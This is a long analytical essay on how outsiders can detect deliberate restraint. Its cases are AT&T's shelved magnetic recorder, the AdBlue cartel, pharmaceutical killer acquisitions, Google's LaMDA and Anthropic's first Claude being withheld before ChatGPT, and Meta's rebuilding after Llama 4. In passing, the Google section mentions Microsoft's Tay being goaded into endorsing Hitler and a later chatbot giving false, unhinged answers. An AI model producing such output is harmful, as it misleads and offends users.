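Magnetic recorders store sound as a pattern of magnetisation on a wire or tape. The Danish inventor Valdemar Poulsen had built one by 1899. In the 1930s an engineer named Hickman built another at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. Soon after he demonstrated it, AT&T ordered the laboratory to stop all research into magnetic storage, according to Gizmodo's *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years*.

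The historian Mark Clark uncovered the story when he found Hickman's laboratory notebook in the Bell archives, and he published his account in 1993. He concluded that senior managers had hidden their own engineers' success. He wrote that AT&T "refused to develop magnetic recording for consumer use" and discouraged other companies from developing it.

The managers feared for the telephone business. MetaFilter's *The very knowledge that it was possible to record a conversation* (2010) quotes their concern that recording would "greatly restrict the use of the telephone", because people might not speak freely if the other person could keep a copy. They were wrong, since people in the United States kept using the telephone after magnetic answering machines went on sale there in 1953.

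Outsiders in the 1930s could have guessed the motive, because AT&T's dislike of recording was no secret. Answering machines based on the phonograph had existed since the early 1920s, and the company's opposition had confined them to large firms with private telephone systems. But outsiders did not know that AT&T's own laboratory had a working magnetic recorder, so they had no reason to think the company was holding anything back. As far as they knew, it might have tried to build one and failed, or never tried.

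Hickman's notebook settled that question. It passes the competence test that Heisenberg failed at Farm Hall, because Hickman built the device himself and recorded the work at the time. But the notebook was found only about sixty years later, and only because AT&T had kept its files and a historian happened to read them.

The notebook also cannot show how much difference AT&T's decision made. Americans eventually got magnetic tape mainly by importing German technology, which suggests that the decision delayed its arrival by some years. But in a conference paper, Clark (1993) describes how social and economic factors slowed the growth of magnetic recording in the United States, so some of the delay might have happened even if Hickman had carried on.

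### What the German carmakers agreed

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage lungs. Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) removes them by spraying AdBlue, a solution of urea in water, into the exhaust. Heat turns the urea into ammonia, which reacts with the nitrogen oxides on a catalyst to form nitrogen and water. Up to a point, spraying more AdBlue makes the exhaust cleaner, but the car then needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills.

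In 2007 European law set limits on nitrogen oxides, to be phased in over several years. Engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, met regularly to develop SCR systems that would satisfy those limits. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory*, the companies also decided at these meetings not to compete by cleaning exhaust more thoroughly than the law required.

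They did this mainly by agreeing on tank sizes. According to the European Commission's (2021) official summary of the case, the companies agreed on 25 June 2009 to use small tanks that would last 10,000 kilometres. For most carmakers that meant 8 to 10 litres, or at most a litre of AdBlue for every 1,000 kilometres. To spray 50% more, a company would have had to fit a larger tank or ask drivers to refill after about 6,700 kilometres. The three companies also told one another how much AdBlue they expected their cars to use, so each could check that the others were not planning to do better. The arrangement lasted until 1 October 2014.

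A carmaker could have innocent reasons for fitting a small tank. It makes the car lighter, which saves fuel, and an early version of *Colluding Against Environmental Regulation* (Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues, 2021) notes that it also frees space in the boot and costs less to make. An engineer who took apart a BMW and found an 8-litre tank would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether BMW had agreed to hold back. Comparing it with a Mercedes or an Audi would have been misleading, because their makers were in the agreement too, and similar tanks in all three cars would have suggested that each company had independently found the sensible size.

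Even someone who knew about the meetings could not have inferred the agreement from them, because much of what the companies did there was legitimate. The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter about the limits of the decision, lists joint work that officials saw no reason to act against. The companies had standardised the AdBlue tank's filler opening so that drivers could use any bottle or pump. They had also developed software together to control the AdBlue dose, but each company set it up separately for its own cars.

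### How a confession exposed them

Daimler reported the cartel, and under European competition law the first member to do so can escape a fine. The Commission searched the companies in 2017 and sent them formal charges in 2019, according to the law firm Ashurst's *The car emission cleaning cartel*. On 8 July 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875,189,000. La Prensa Latina's *EU fines BMW and Volkswagen 875 million euros for breaching antitrust rules* puts Volkswagen's share at €502 million and BMW's at about €373 million. This was the first European cartel decision based only on companies restricting technical development.

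Daimler had a strong incentive to confess, so its word alone would have been weaker evidence. But Volkswagen and BMW also admitted taking part, although it cost them hundreds of millions of euros. Autovista24's *Emissions-cartel manufacturers fined by European Commission* (2021) adds that Volkswagen had also applied for leniency, while BMW argued its case before it settled. The Commission had also suspected the companies of holding back filters for petrol cars, but dropped that charge for lack of evidence.

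The cartel is easy to confuse with the 2015 scandal over Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests. According to Reed Smith's *EC imposes €875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021), the Commission had no indications that the three companies had coordinated on defeat devices, which make a car's exhaust cleaning work well in the test and worse on the road. The two matters do involve some of the same equipment. A July 2026 judgment (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2026) describes roughly 40 alleged defeat devices, of which around seven supposedly recognised the test itself and some of the others concerned how cars dosed AdBlue.

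The two kinds of misconduct also require different evidence. Anyone with the right instruments can catch emissions cheating by measuring a car's exhaust on the road, but such measurements cannot show what the maker could have built and chose not to. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's head of competition policy, said that the companies "possessed the technology to reduce harmful emissions beyond what was legally required", and she could be confident of this because they had acknowledged it.

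In *Colluding Against Environmental Regulation*, the economists Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues (2026) take a harsher view of the agreement, treating the small tanks as a way for the companies to break the pollution rules together. Their model of the European car market from 2007 to 2018 implies that each company faced much lower expected penalties by breaking the rules jointly than alone. They estimate that car buyers and the companies gained, but that the extra pollution left society €1.57 billion to €5.57 billion worse off.

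An AI lab that holds back on its own has no partner who could earn immunity by reporting it. It has probably broken no law, so nobody inside has a fine to escape. The closest equivalent to Daimler would be a researcher who leaves and talks, and who would usually have something to lose by talking. If several labs secretly agreed to slow down together, one of them might have a reason to confess. Until one did, outsiders who compared each lab with its rivals would see nothing unusual.

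### Comparing drugs by who bought them

Large drug companies often buy small ones that have a promising drug in development. If the new drug would compete with something the buyer already sells, the buyer may profit by closing the project. Economists who studied such deals called them "killer acquisitions".

The American company Questcor appears to have deliberately shelved a drug that competed with its own. It had a monopoly with Acthar, a drug for rare conditions including infantile spasms. In 2013 it bought the US rights to Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, and then did not develop it. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, accused Questcor of having "thwarted a nascent challenge to its Acthar monopoly".

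Most drug projects fail for ordinary reasons, so a single abandoned project is weak evidence that a company shelved it deliberately. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) tries "to uncover an unobservable strategic motive" by tracking 16,015 projects that 4,637 firms began between 1989 and 2010. It uses a commercial database that records events such as new patent applications and clinical trials. Other companies bought the firms behind 22% of the projects.

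They then split the bought projects by whether each one overlapped with the buyer's business, meaning that the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same disease by the same biological mechanism. Nearly a quarter did. All the bought projects had gone through the disruption of a takeover, but the buyer had an existing product to protect only when the projects overlapped.

Companies rarely announce that they have given up on a drug. Only 14% of the projects that Cunningham and colleagues studied had a reported termination, though earlier research put the true failure rate above 80%. They therefore checked whether each project had any recorded development activity in a given year. They compared each project with its own earlier record, and with drugs of the same age that targeted the same disease through the same mechanism.

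| Project | Chance of development activity in a year |
|---|---|
| Average for the whole sample | 19.9% |
| Bought, no overlap | 17.5% |
| Bought, overlapping | 13.4% |

The fall from 19.9% to 17.5% is what usually happens after a takeover. Overlap adds a further fall of 4.1 points, which is 23.4% of 17.5. In the three years before the purchase, the two groups of bought projects had developed at statistically indistinguishable rates. This supports the comparison's assumption that they would have continued to develop at similar rates if the buyers' incentives had been the same.

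Cunningham and colleagues used these rates to estimate how many deals were killer acquisitions.

1. They assumed that a killer acquisition has no chance of further development, and that every other overlapping deal goes as well as a deal without overlap, at 17.5%.
2. If a fraction n of overlapping deals are killers, the average rate for overlapping deals is (1 − n) × 17.5%.
3. Setting this equal to the observed 13.4% gives n = 23.4%.
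4. Overlapping deals make up 22.7% of all acquisitions, and 23.4% of 22.7% is 5.3%, or about 46 deals a year.

If the innocent deals would instead have had the average project's development rate of 19.9%, the share rises to 7.4%, or 63 deals a year. A different calculation, based on projects with no activity after the purchase, gives a minimum of 29 a year. All these estimates assume that overlap affects development only through the buyer's motive.

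### Other reasons to drop an overlapping drug

The fall was larger among firms that had just one drug, which counts against the explanation that buyers acquired several projects and kept only the best. The drugs that buyers started afterwards were no more chemically similar to the one they had bought, which suggests they weren't after the firm's technology. They don't seem to have wanted its scientists either, since only 22% of the inventors moved to the buyer, and those who did filed about 30% fewer patents than before. Buyers also didn't pay less for overlapping firms, as they probably would have if they were buying projects that had already failed.

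*"Killer Acquisitions" in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, from the consulting firm Economists Incorporated, raises a harder objection. A buyer that already makes a similar drug understands the science better than other buyers, so it may simply recognise a failing project sooner. Cunningham and colleagues rely on this expertise when they argue that such buyers are unlikely to have bought bad drugs by mistake, but it could also help a buyer find the flaws once it has seen all the data.

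The best answer is that the fall depends on how much the buyer has to lose. Overlap reduced the yearly chance of development by 6.5 percentage points where few competing drugs were on the market, but had no detectable effect where there were more. The fall was also concentrated among buyers whose own patents had years left to run. The time left on a patent affects a buyer's motive for killing a competing drug, but should not affect its scientific expertise. However, the difference between more and less competitive markets is only marginally significant, and the patent result comes from a small sample and changes a lot with the method.

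Cunningham and colleagues also found that overlapping deals, unlike other deals, clustered just below the size at which companies usually had to notify American regulators before an acquisition. Of the drugs in deals up to 5% below this threshold, 1.8% eventually reached the market, compared with 9.1% of those in deals up to 5% above it. They found no such difference around an imaginary threshold at a lower price.

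An honest buyer might also want to avoid a review, since regulators are most likely to delay a deal between competitors. That could explain the clustering, but not why so few of the drugs bought in deals just below the threshold succeeded.

Barnett (2024), in *"Killer Acquisitions" Reexamined*, objects mainly to governments in the United States and Europe using such findings to justify stricter rules for takeovers in digital markets, a case Barnett thinks rests on "meager support". This is a fair warning about applying the result outside the drug industry, but it does less to weaken the finding about drugs. Cunningham and colleagues are also cautious about extending the result to technology companies, which have weaker patent protection, often buy start-ups for their staff, and leave fewer data for researchers.

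### A pattern is not a verdict

Suppose Cunningham and colleagues are entirely right, and an outsider learns that a company bought an overlapping drug project and that nothing more happened to it. How likely is it that the project stopped because of the overlap?

About 71% of bought projects without overlap never showed any development activity after the purchase. For overlapping projects the figure was 14.9 points higher, or about 86%. So of 100 overlapping projects, about 86 stopped, and 71 of those would have stopped anyway. Only 15 of the 86, or about one in six, stopped because of the overlap. An outsider who accused the buyer every time would be wrong in five cases out of six. (A buyer may also have meant to kill a drug that was going to fail regardless, and these figures can't identify such cases.)

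The method detects restraint in a population of projects because ordinary failures occur in both groups and largely cancel out when the groups are compared. It can't rule out ordinary failure for a single project. Joskow and Kahn had the same difficulty with individual power plants in California.

The European Commission paid for a study that tried to go further and judge individual deals. In *Ex-post evaluation*, Buccirossi, Marrazzo and colleagues (2024) started with every drug-industry transaction they could find from 2014 to 2018, including takeovers, licences and research agreements, and narrowed the list step by step.

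| Deals remaining | Number |
|---|---|
| All transactions found | 6,315 |
| Public sources show which drugs the deal covered | 3,193 |
| The deal involved closely overlapping projects | 240 |
| At least one overlapping project later stopped | 183 |
| No evident technical or safety reason for stopping | 92 |
| Still suspicious after checks by hand | 89 |

Buccirossi and colleagues could not tell how many of 89 suspicious deals were killer acquisitions. They trained a statistical model to pick out the most suspicious ones, but a manual review found no clearer evidence for those than for the rest. The team included pharmaceutical experts, who read company announcements, trial records and the trade press for about half of the deals. They typically could not tell whether two drugs would have competed, whether a project had stopped for a sound medical reason, or whether its owner would have dropped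 it without the deal. The three deals they removed from the list were easy to rule out because the supposedly discontinued drug was still in development.

They concluded that settling such cases depends largely on companies' internal documents. The 89 deals are therefore a list for investigators to work through. The list doesn't establish that companies killed 89 drugs, and the lack of proof doesn't suggest that the companies were innocent.

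### Five labs instead of sixteen thousand drugs

To use this design on AI labs, an analyst would need many projects, a public record of each one's progress, and a group of similar projects whose owners had no reason to hold back. Frontier labs provide very little of this.

The most obvious difficulty is that there are too few projects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 17.5% and 13.4% at the usual 5% significance level, an analyst using a simple comparison needs about 1,200 project-years in each group. If five labs each ran four large projects a year that outsiders could follow, and had a reason to hold back on half of them, collecting that much data would take 120 years. But if restraint drastically cut a project's yearly chance of progress, say from 90% to 30%, about a dozen project-years in each group would be enough.

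Finding a comparison group is a more serious problem, because more time would not solve it. Every frontier lab has some of the same fears about its models and faces some of the same pressure to race, so none can serve as the lab without a motive for restraint. Smaller developers may have less reason to hold back, but they also have less money and fewer chips, and the design only works if the groups differ in motive alone.

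Labs also react to one another. If one slows down, a rival may speed up to take its customers or slow down because it faces less competition, and either response would distort the comparison between them. Cunningham and colleagues checked for a similar reaction among drug firms and found no sign that firms nobody had bought were developing more drugs in response. But one closed project makes little difference to the others in an industry with thousands of firms, whereas each of five labs chooses its speed partly based on how fast the others are going.

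Cunningham and colleagues found that buyers closed overlapping drug projects, and found no evidence that they merely slowed them. An AI lab that holds back may instead be more likely to run fewer experiments or delay a training run, which is much harder to detect than the end of a project.

Comparing projects within the same lab would avoid some of these problems. Suppose a lab's leaders were worried about models that can break into computer systems, but not about models that translate or transcribe speech. Poor management or a shortage of chips would probably slow all these projects, while restraint would slow mainly the work on models that can break into systems. An analyst with a list of the lab's projects and their budgets could look for that difference, much as Cunningham and colleagues compared projects that came from the same small firm.

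But labs don't publish such lists, and the projects are not really separate. The same pretraining run can make a model better at both hacking and translation. If leaders delay the run because they fear the hacking, they also delay the translation, and the lab will just look slow at everything to outsiders.

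## Chatbots that Google and Anthropic did not release before ChatGPT

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google and Anthropic had each already built a chatbot and decided not to release it to the general public. Google had described its chatbot in research papers, so outsiders knew about it but had to guess why Google was holding it back. Anthropic had published research on chat assistants but had not told the public about its chatbot. Much of the missing information about both chatbots came out in one week of March 2023, far sooner than the truth about Iraq's weapons or Bell Laboratories' recorder.

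### What Google published and what it withheld

Google's chatbot, first called Meena, began as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, a Google subsidiary. In January 2020, *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong et al., 2020) gave competitors much of what they would need to copy it. The researchers described Meena's design, how they filtered the 40 billion words of social media conversation it learned from, and the computing they used (30 days on 2,048 processor cores). They also put sample conversations online. Human raters judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. Meena averaged 79% on these two measures, compared with 86% for people and 56% for the best of the other chatbots.

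When Google announced its chatbot Meena, it released neither a demo nor the model. Adiwardana and Luong (2020) wrote in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* that they were "not currently releasing an external research demo" because of the challenges of safety and bias, but that they might share the model in the coming months to help other researchers.

In May 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented a successor called LaMDA by playing two recorded conversations, in which it answered questions as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. In the accompanying post, *LaMDA*, Google promised to bring conversation into more products, but said its highest priority was to minimise risks such as bias, hateful speech and misleading information. Pichai also admitted on stage that LaMDA could not always give a coherent or relevant answer, according to Engadget's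 *Google's LaMDA AI can have a 'natural' conversation*.

Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues published the details the following January in *LaMDA* (2022). LaMDA had about fifty times as many parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, as Meena. Google trained LaMDA on 1,024 chips for about 58 days, and had trained Meena on the same number of chips (2,048 cores) for about half as long. Google was still doing research on chatbots while it kept them from the public.

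The paper also described LaMDA's faults openly. Testers could trace only 73% of its responses containing factual claims to a known source, and it was still far from the standard of human writers on safety. Thoppilan and colleagues called the work a recipe that might eventually lead to finished products, and Google Research's *LaMDA* (2022), a post about the paper, described the paper's way of measuring safety as "very early work". According to a footnote, De Freitas and his co-author Noam Shazeer had left Google. Shazeer had helped to invent the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models.

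By late 2022, an outsider could be sure that Google knew how to build a chatbot, because Google had published dated test results before it had any failure to explain. That is much better evidence than the German physicists could offer. But the papers that reported those results also gave reasons to think the product wasn't finished.

### Why Google waited

On 7 March 2023, The Wall Street Journal reported on Google's internal arguments. Fox Business republished the article as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Meena's developers had wanted at least a limited release, like the one OpenAI had given GPT-2, an earlier language model. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the project until 2020, said that Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness.

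De Freitas and Shazeer then tried to get LaMDA into Google Assistant, a voice helper with more than 500 million monthly users. Google itself had named Assistant as a product that might use the technology, according to 9to5Google's *Google has looked at integrating LaMDA into Assistant since 2020* (2023). The Assistant team ran experiments, but executives would not approve a public demonstration. Pichai asked the two researchers to stay without promising a release, and they left in late 2021 to found Character Technologies.

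People familiar with the decisions told the Journal that executives feared for Google's reputation and for its search advertising, which brought in most of its parent company's $283 billion in revenue in 2022. They had reasons beyond LaMDA's own faults. In 2016 Microsoft had withdrawn a chatbot called Tay after users goaded it into supporting Hitler. In late 2020 the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru said that Google had fired her in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. Google denied firing her. Google also considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022, according to Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had come to believe that it was sentient. Lemoine said the company dropped the plan when his claims began to cause controversy. Google later fired him, so he is not a neutral witness, and by his account he was also the cause of the delay. At its conference that May, Google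 announced a more limited app called AI Test Kitchen, and in August it began letting people sign up to try a few restricted LaMDA demonstrations.

Character released its own chatbot in 2022. Two of LaMDA's leading researchers launched it within about a year of leaving Google, using similar technology, which suggests that Google's obstacle was the decision to release. The comparison is rough because Character's users chatted with imitations of people such as Socrates, and invented facts do less harm in those chats than in a search engine.

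### Google's change of course

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, employees asked at a company meeting whether Google was losing its lead. Pichai and Jeff Dean, who ran its AI division, answered that mistakes would hurt Google more than a start-up because users might lose trust in its other products, according to Gizmodo, citing CNBC. By 1 February 2023, Fortune (2023) had reported on an internal memo in which one of Google's teams was told to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT". Google announced Bard, a chatbot based partly on LaMDA, on 6 February, 68 days after ChatGPT's release.

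This comes close to the separating change described earlier. ChatGPT's success greatly increased what Google stood to lose by waiting, but it did not make LaMDA more accurate. Google told the Journal that, because there was now so much excitement, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect, and Bard's preview that month did contain factual errors. A company that didn't know how to build a chatbot could hardly have announced one in ten weeks. Google had been holding back a product that it could have released in some form, and it lowered its standard when it had more to lose by waiting.

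Google's leaders nevertheless kept defending the company's earlier caution. In February 2023 Pichai reminded employees that some of Google's most successful products had not been first to market but had earned people's trust. In March a spokesman told the Journal that there was a big gap between a research prototype and a reliable product. In an April interview, Pichai said that Google's search engine would let people converse with a language model. *It's time for Sundar Pichai to step up and be more clear* (Meyer, 2023) describes the interview as frustratingly vague about the plans. In none of these statements did Google call its caution a mistake. Microsoft's experience gave Google's defense some support, since Microsoft had to limit its own new chatbot in February after users reported false and sometimes unhinged answers.

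| Question about Google | What outsiders could know in November 2022 | What later came out |
|---|---|---|
| Could it build a chatbot? | Yes, from its papers of 2020 and 2022 | The same |
| Why had it not released one widely? | It cited safety, bias and unreliable answers | Executives also feared for its reputation and search business |
| Did anyone inside object? | Two leading researchers had left and started a chatbot company | They had pushed for a release for years and were frustrated by the refusals |
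| Had it come close to a release? | Yes, it had opened sign-ups for limited LaMDA demonstrations in August 2022 | It had also considered releasing a version of LaMDA that May, according to Lemoine |

### The first Claude

Anthropic's case was harder for outsiders to judge because they did not know there was anything to explain. Former OpenAI employees had founded the company in 2021, and in 2022 it was known for research on AI safety. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., April 2022) described chat assistants that Anthropic had trained and included sample conversations. Outsiders could therefore tell that the company knew how to build a chatbot. But it had none on the market, and the natural explanation was that it had not tried to turn its research into a product.

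On 8 March 2023, the day after the Journal's article about Google, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gave a different explanation. The company said it had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research "rather than public deployments". It said it had begun releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The disclosure, two sentences in the middle of a long essay, came about a year after the training and more than three months after ChatGPT's release.

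Roose (2023) spent weeks at Anthropic and reported in *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI* that the company had kept the model private because employees feared how people might misuse it. Perrigo writes in *Inside Anthropic*, a profile for TIME, that training ended in the summer of 2022 and that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, found the decision to hold the model back difficult. Spring and summer may refer to different stages of the work, but both are well before ChatGPT's release.

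Amodei later gave a third reason on a podcast. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, he said Anthropic had worried that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. The three reasons are compatible, and Amodei didn't make up the third one later. The 2023 essay had already linked the release to the shrinking gap between Claude and public models, which makes sense only if Anthropic was worried about pushing the frontier forward.

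The evidence still comes mostly from Anthropic. Its April 2022 paper shows that the company could train chat assistants by then, but doesn't mention Claude. The best outside support is a news feature published by Inside Retail, which reports that rumours of Anthropic's project had reached OpenAI by mid-November 2022. This confirms that Claude existed before ChatGPT, but not that it was ready in the spring. The timing of Claude's public launch also supports Anthropic's account. It came in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT, which would have been very fast for a company that had only started work in response.

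| Question about Anthropic | What outsiders could know in November 2022 | What later came out |
|---|---|---|
| Did it have a chatbot? | It had described research assistants in April 2022, but only rumours of a further project had reached OpenAI | Yes, it had trained the first Claude by the spring or summer of 2022 |
| Why had it not released one? | It appeared to be a research company without a product | It says it put safety research first and feared misuse and a race |
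| Who could confirm this? | Only insiders | Anthropic, its chief executive and employees, with some support from accounts of OpenAI |

### Can a secret delay be a signal?

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used the delay as an example in *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 paper on how governments and companies can make their intentions believable. Helen Toner, one of its authors, was on OpenAI's board at the time. *Decoding Intentions* defines costly signals as statements or actions that will leave the sender worse off if it backs down or breaks its promise, and divides them into four types.

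| Type of signal | How it works | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | The sender makes a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break | A promise to test models |
| Sunk costs | The sender pays at the start | Building test facilities |
| Installment costs | The sender keeps paying in the future | Continuing checks on how data centres use their chips |
| Reducible costs | The sender pays at the start but can earn some of it back | Research to make models easier to interpret |

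CSET classed Claude's delay as an installment cost because Anthropic accepted the loss of future revenue. CSET argued that waiting until another company had released a similar product showed that Anthropic was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to set off among its competitors.

Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude could not have signaled restraint to outsiders in 2022. They saw research on chat assistants but no product and no mention of Claude, and they would have seen the same if Anthropic had tried and failed to turn the research into a product, or had never tried. The likelihood ratio was therefore 1. The delay also fits CSET's own definition of a costly signal badly, because that definition requires the sender to lose something by backing down. Anthropic gave something up by waiting, but it had made no public promise about Claude, so it would not have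 been penalized for releasing it.

OpenAI, the one group of outsiders that did hear about the project, seems to have drawn nearly the opposite conclusion. According to Inside Retail, it had considered launching a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023, but the rumours about Anthropic "galvanized" its chief executive, Sam Altman. ChatGPT came out within weeks. OpenAI had apparently heard about Claude without learning that Anthropic meant to hold it back, and a rival's unreleased product looks like a threat if you expect it to launch soon. Amodei said on the podcast that the delay had probably gained the world a few months. If the rumours brought ChatGPT forward from March 2023 to November 2022, they offset part of that gain.

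People could learn something about Anthropic from the delay only after March 2023. How much they could learn depends on what *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls fakeability, which is how easily a lab can send a signal without doing what it stands for. Any lab can claim that it had a strong model a year ago and kept it private on principle. Lying would have been risky for Anthropic, because dozens of employees knew the dates and any of them could have left and contradicted it. But labs also choose which delays to reveal, and they have little reason to publicise models they held back for being bad. A delay is easier to check if the lab announces it while it is happening, as Anthropic did in 2026 with a later model, Claude Mythos Preview.

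### Several motives for one decision

Both companies had several reasons for waiting, and it may be a mistake to look for a single real one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a chatbot would be worth 4 to a company. Its leaders count 2 against release because the product is unfinished, 3 because it might harm users, and 4 because it might harm the company's reputation. These worries add up to 9, so they wait. They would still wait without any one of the worries, because the other two would add up to at least 5. In this example, the possible harm to users adds to the case for waiting but would not be enough on its own. So a leader who says "we would have held it back for safety alone" may be wrong, and so may a critic who says that safety made no difference.

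Now a competitor's success raises the value of a release from 4 to 10, and the company releases its chatbot even though every worry is as large as before. Outsiders can infer that the worries added up to between 4 and 10, but not how much each contributed.

Google's worries about its reputation and about users' safety were also hard to separate in principle. A chatbot that gives someone dangerous advice harms both the user and Google, so an executive who cared only about the company's reputation would have imposed many of the same tests as one who cared only about users. Commercial motives may explain Google's reversal after ChatGPT, but an executive concerned about safety could also have changed course, reasoning that keeping LaMDA from people who already had ChatGPT would prevent less harm. Anthropic used much the same reasoning to justify releasing Claude.

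Anthropic had commercial reasons to wait as well. Amodei told Fortune that when the company began, its founders had no idea how or when it would make money. In the summer of 2022 it had about 50 employees. In 2022 it also received more than $500 million from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, so it could afford to go without customers for a while. FTX collapsed that November, and by the time Anthropic released Claude it was looking for other investors to pay for larger models. Waiting was therefore probably easier to afford in mid-2022 than it would have been a year later. Still, an early release might have won Anthropic much of the attention that went to ChatGPT, and Amodei says the delay had a clear business cost.

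Roose mentions sceptics who think that labs exaggerate the danger of their models to make them sound powerful. A story about a chatbot too risky to release would serve that purpose only if people heard it, and Anthropic did not tell it for about a year.

Restraint is deliberate if a lab's leaders decided to do less than they could, whatever their motive. The evidence that the unreleased chatbots reflect such a decision rather than ordinary failure is strong for Google and fairly strong for Anthropic.

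### Withholding a product and slowing research

Both companies held back deployment, meaning the release of a model to users, but neither case shows restraint in capability work. Google's LaMDA was fifty times larger than its earlier model, Meena. Google also published its methods, which helped competitors build their own chatbots while it kept its own from the public. Anthropic, by contrast, generally does not publish capability research because it does not want to speed up the field, but this also prevents outsiders from seeing how fast its own research is going.

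Outsiders need to know only when a model was ready and when the public could use it to show that a lab held back a product. The release date is public, and papers, former employees or rumours from a rival may reveal when the model was ready. Held-back research is harder to show, because outsiders would have to know what the lab could have discovered if it had tried harder, and there is no dated record of experiments it didn't run.

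Release dates alone cannot fill that gap, because each one depends on both how long a lab took to build a model and how long it then waited to release it. For example, three labs could all start in month 0.

| Lab | First model finished | First release | Second model finished | Second release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast research, waits 9 months each time | Month 12 | Month 21 | Month 24 | Month 33 |
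| Slow research, never waits | Month 21 | Month 21 | Month 42 | Month 42 |
| Fast research, waits 9 months and then 18 | Month 12 | Month 21 | Month 24 | Month 42 |

After one release, the three labs look identical. The second release distinguishes the first lab, because a constant wait delays every model equally and doesn't change the time between releases, while slow research lengthens it. The third lab, which waits longer with each model, still looks exactly like the slow one, even though by month 42 it has had its second model for a year and a half and may be well into developing its fourth.

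Holding back a product can even speed up research. A chatbot with millions of users takes many chips to run, and a lab that keeps its model private can use those chips for experiments instead. An outsider could therefore conclude from the lack of a product that the whole lab had slowed down when its research had sped up.

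## Meta after Llama 4: what failure looks like in hiring and spending

Outsiders can't tell from release dates whether a lab works slowly or works fast and waits, but they can look at what it does after it falls behind. A lab that tried and failed will probably try to fix what went wrong, which a lab that is holding back has no need to do. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is an example of a lab that tried to fix a failure. Its leaders openly wanted to lead the field, and reporters learned within weeks that its biggest model had disappointed the people building it.

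### From Llama 4 to Muse Wonder

Meta released the first Llama 4 models in April 2025 without the largest, Behemoth, which it had publicly presented as better than rival models. Behemoth's internal release date slipped from April to June and then to "fall or later" because engineers were struggling to improve the model much. Fortune's *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (2025) gives this account, based on reporting by The Wall Street Journal. investingLive's *Meta delays rollout of flagship AI model amid internal performance concerns* (2025), another summary of the same reporting, adds that executives were frustrated with the Llama 4 team and might restructure the AI product group.

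Meta had never publicly promised a release date for Behemoth, so outsiders learned the length of the delay only from insiders. The reported reason was that the model was barely better than earlier ones, which is ordinary failure. Someone who knew only that Meta had announced a powerful model and then held it back might have mistaken the delay for caution. A shortage of money probably didn't cause it, since Meta planned about $72 billion of capital spending that year, most of it for AI.

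Meta responded that summer by committing $14.3 billion to Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hiring Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. It also recruited other AI experts at what The Republic's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025) calls "eye-popping compensation levels". In October 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors he was "very focused on establishing Meta as the leading frontier AI lab", according to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates* (2025).

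The new division launched a model called Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. Two months later, outside developers still had no public way to build on it, which *Meta's Muse Spark Faces API Delays and Developer Challenges* (Miller, 2026) attributes to bugs and infrastructure problems. *The Pulse* (Gergely, 2026), a newsletter for software engineers, rated the model behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic but ahead of Google's. Meta released Muse Wonder on 12 October. *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026) reports that Muse Wonder matched or beat the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models in Meta's own benchmark results. Meta took about eighteen months after Llama 4 to release a model it could call competitive.

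Once it had a success to announce, Meta was frank about how much it had needed to change. Its launch post, *Muse Wonder* (2026), refers to a "ground-up overhaul" that began fourteen months earlier and to "rebuilding our stack from first principles". A lab that was satisfied with its methods and was just using them less would have had no reason to replace them.

### The repair test

Failure and restraint make different predictions about five things that outsiders can partly see.

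| Evidence | A lab that failed and still wants to lead | A lab that is holding back | Meta, 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job postings | More openings in the work that went wrong | Few new openings in capability work | Planned to add technical staff in 2026, then planned to close open positions |
| Pay | High offers to outside experts | Little reason to outbid rivals | Very high offers |
| Senior departures | Leaders of the failed work go, and outsiders replace them | Ambitious researchers go, and nobody replaces them | Researchers left and others arrived |
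| Reorganisation | New leaders and methods for the work that failed | Little change, or a shift to other work | A new division under a new head |
| Capital spending | Rises | Levels off once existing contracts end | Roughly doubled |

Pay is the clearest sign that Meta did not fall behind on purpose. In October 2025 the company told investors that employee compensation would be the second largest cause of rising costs in 2026, because of the people it had hired during 2025, "particularly AI talent". A lab that was content to stay behind would have had little reason to pay so much for its rivals' researchers.

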